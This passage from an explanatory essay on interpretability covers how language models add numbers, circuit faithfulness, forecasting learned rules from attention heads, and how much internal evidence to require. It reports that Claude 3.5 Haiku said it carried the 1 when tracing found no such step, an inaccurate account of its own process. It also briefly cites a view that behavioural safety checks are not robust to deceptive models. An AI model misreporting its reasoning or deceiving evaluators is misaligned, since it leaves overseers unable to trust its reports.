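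They also checked whether the components they had found were sufficient. They replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over many arithmetic prompts, which removes information about the particular problem. Removing a component's contribution in this or a similar way is called ablation. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{none}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{none}}},$$

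where $L$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, relative to its top answer. The subscripts refer to the circuit alone, the model with every component averaged, and the full model. If these values were 0.968, 0.2 and 1, the faithfulness would be 0.768/0.8, or 0.96.

Nikankin and colleagues measured an average faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama3-8B, their main example. They used only problems that the model already answered correctly, so the circuit describes how the model succeeds, and 0.96 is not the share of all arithmetic problems that the circuit solves.

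### How language models add

Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them respond to simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of those answers. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of answers ending in 8, and a third does the same for answers between 140 and 160. None of these neurons can subtract, but 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely.

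Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types, each with its own rule, and called the result a "bag of heuristics". If this account is right, disabling one type should mainly affect the problems its rule applies to. When they did this, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the correct answer.

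*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute that uses 30 million features, which are easier to interpret. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

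The replacement only approximates the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on the original. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, for example, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36 under the journal's numbering. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, matching the final digit of 9 + 9.

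This experiment provides evidence for the last link in the chain proposed earlier, that the benchmark and the target task use the same computation. It also counts against digit-carrying, the mechanism in the invented invoice example. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had carried the 1, but the tracing found no such procedure. A model's own explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of its mechanism. The tracing covers only sums answered in one step, and a model that writes out its working may well carry digits in the text.

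Other researchers describe addition differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. To add 59 to 36 on a clock with ten hours, the hand starts at 6 and moves forward 9 hours to 5, the last digit of 95. They found this in GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention heads compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

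These accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could take its input from such a dial. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a harder case in machine translation, where a model might represent gender directly or might use a person's profession as a stand-in. Other researchers could reproduce the evidence for both interpretations, and the only way to decide between them would be to test where their predictions differ on new kinds of input.

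### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

Even a well-supported circuit may be a poor guide to a model's failures. Nikankin and colleagues found more relevant neurons for the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than for those it got right, the opposite of what they expected. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested forecasting directly. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. To see which rule each model had learned, they tested it on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers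 of each bracket but in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues tried to predict the result from the models' attention heads, using only strings of the familiar kind. Some heads distinguish positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the last position in "())". They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so its absence was less informative.

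They also tested the forecasts on models they had not used to fit the predictors. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Randomly withheld models | Models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
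| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Researchers did not need to look inside the models when they had already seen others with the same number of layers and training settings. Looking inside helped when those settings were new. But the general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical head, so the forecast did not depend on understanding what the head does.

Some of the heads also worked against the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head weight all earlier positions equally. With one type of hierarchical head, this made models follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but with another type it made them follow the rule more.

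Li and colleagues' result has the same form as a proposed emergent constraint, with the head as $X$, the rule as $Y$ and the 270 models as the ensemble. They suggest that some of the heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule. They argue that forecasting is worthwhile even without a causal explanation, but until someone establishes why the correlation exists, there is little reason to expect it in models built or trained very differently.

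The ablations reduced accuracy on the familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but their effects on the new strings were substantial. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. A component that seems unimportant on a benchmark may therefore matter a great deal on other inputs, and a study that intervenes only on familiar inputs could miss it.

A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions, each with about 19 million parameters. Of the 59 models with the relevant kind of head, 76% followed the grammatical rule on new sentences. Based on the published figures, about 67% of all 79 models did so, so having the head is a fairly weak sign that a model follows the rule. Ablating the head also changed almost nothing. In both experiments, researchers knew the two rules a model might follow and had dozens of comparable models, which they rarely have when studying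 a commercial language model.

### Forecasts for larger models

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's individual answers would be correct after the wording, language or format of the questions changed. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

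In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two limits. Earlier work had proposed that the model compares the price with each limit, and Huang and colleagues found where it represents the results. To assess a new answer, they copy its representation from that question into its processing of other questions that it has answered correctly. If the outputs change as the proposed computation implies, they predict that the new answer is correct.

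This method did best in eight of ten tests with altered questions. After the currency format changed, for example, it scored 0.86 on the same scale as the table above, while the model's confidence in its answer scored at most 0.63. The method did less well where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On unaltered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, it scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81.

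Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role are the most reliable predictors. They were predicting when a single model's computation would fail, so it makes sense to check the computation itself. Li and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this conclusion, were predicting which of many models had learned a rule, and a side effect of learning can reveal that. Even in Huang and colleagues' study, a causal role was not sufficient, because some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these representations correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

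In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a harder test using olympiad mathematics and leading open competition models. Entrants must predict whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after the organizers change details such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. In trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on internal representations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69% (±10 points). Neither method identifies the computation that solves the problem.

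### How much evidence to require

The BERT experiment is a good reason to require more than a benchmark score, but the diagnostic test exposed the difference without anyone looking inside the models. If users know how their own inputs will differ from the benchmark, testing the model on those inputs is usually easier and more convincing than tracing a circuit. Internal evidence is more valuable when nobody knows which inputs to test, or when the correct answers are unavailable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models, but they consider it unclear whether present interpretability methods are good enough for such cases.

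Current methods explain only a small part of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that circuit analysis does not scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that many circuits are specific to one model or task.

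A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that a circuit from one variant of a task may explain another variant poorly, and that one circuit can combine the mechanisms of two tasks and still be about as faithful as separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a model has a single general method.

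These limits are most serious for broad abilities such as research and planning. Lindsey and colleagues found a form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model represented candidate words for the end of the line, and changing those representations changed the line. They saw this in about half the poems they examined. But choosing a rhyme several words ahead is very different from planning a month of experiments, so explaining how a model does the first gives little reason to expect it to succeed at the second.

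Requiring a traced mechanism would therefore leave nearly every claim about a broad ability unconfirmed for now. That seems to describe the evidence accurately, and people can still use scores cautiously, as climate scientists use partly confirmed constraints. Partial evidence can still refute a proposed mechanism, as it did for carrying digits, or identify answers that need checking. It can also suggest better tests, which *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* recommends for finding failures that existing benchmarks miss.

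The two paths for addition suggest one such test. If one path estimates a sum as 92 and the other gives a final digit of 5, the nearest candidate is 95. An estimate of 88 would give 85. When the estimating path fails and the final-digit path works, the error should therefore be a multiple of ten. Someone who wants to use the model to check invoices could give it a few thousand sums of the relevant size and see whether its errors are multiples of ten. If they are, a separate check of the tens digit would catch many of them. If they aren't, the model probably adds those numbers in some other way, and the explanation found for 36 + 59 should not be used to predict its accuracy on invoices.
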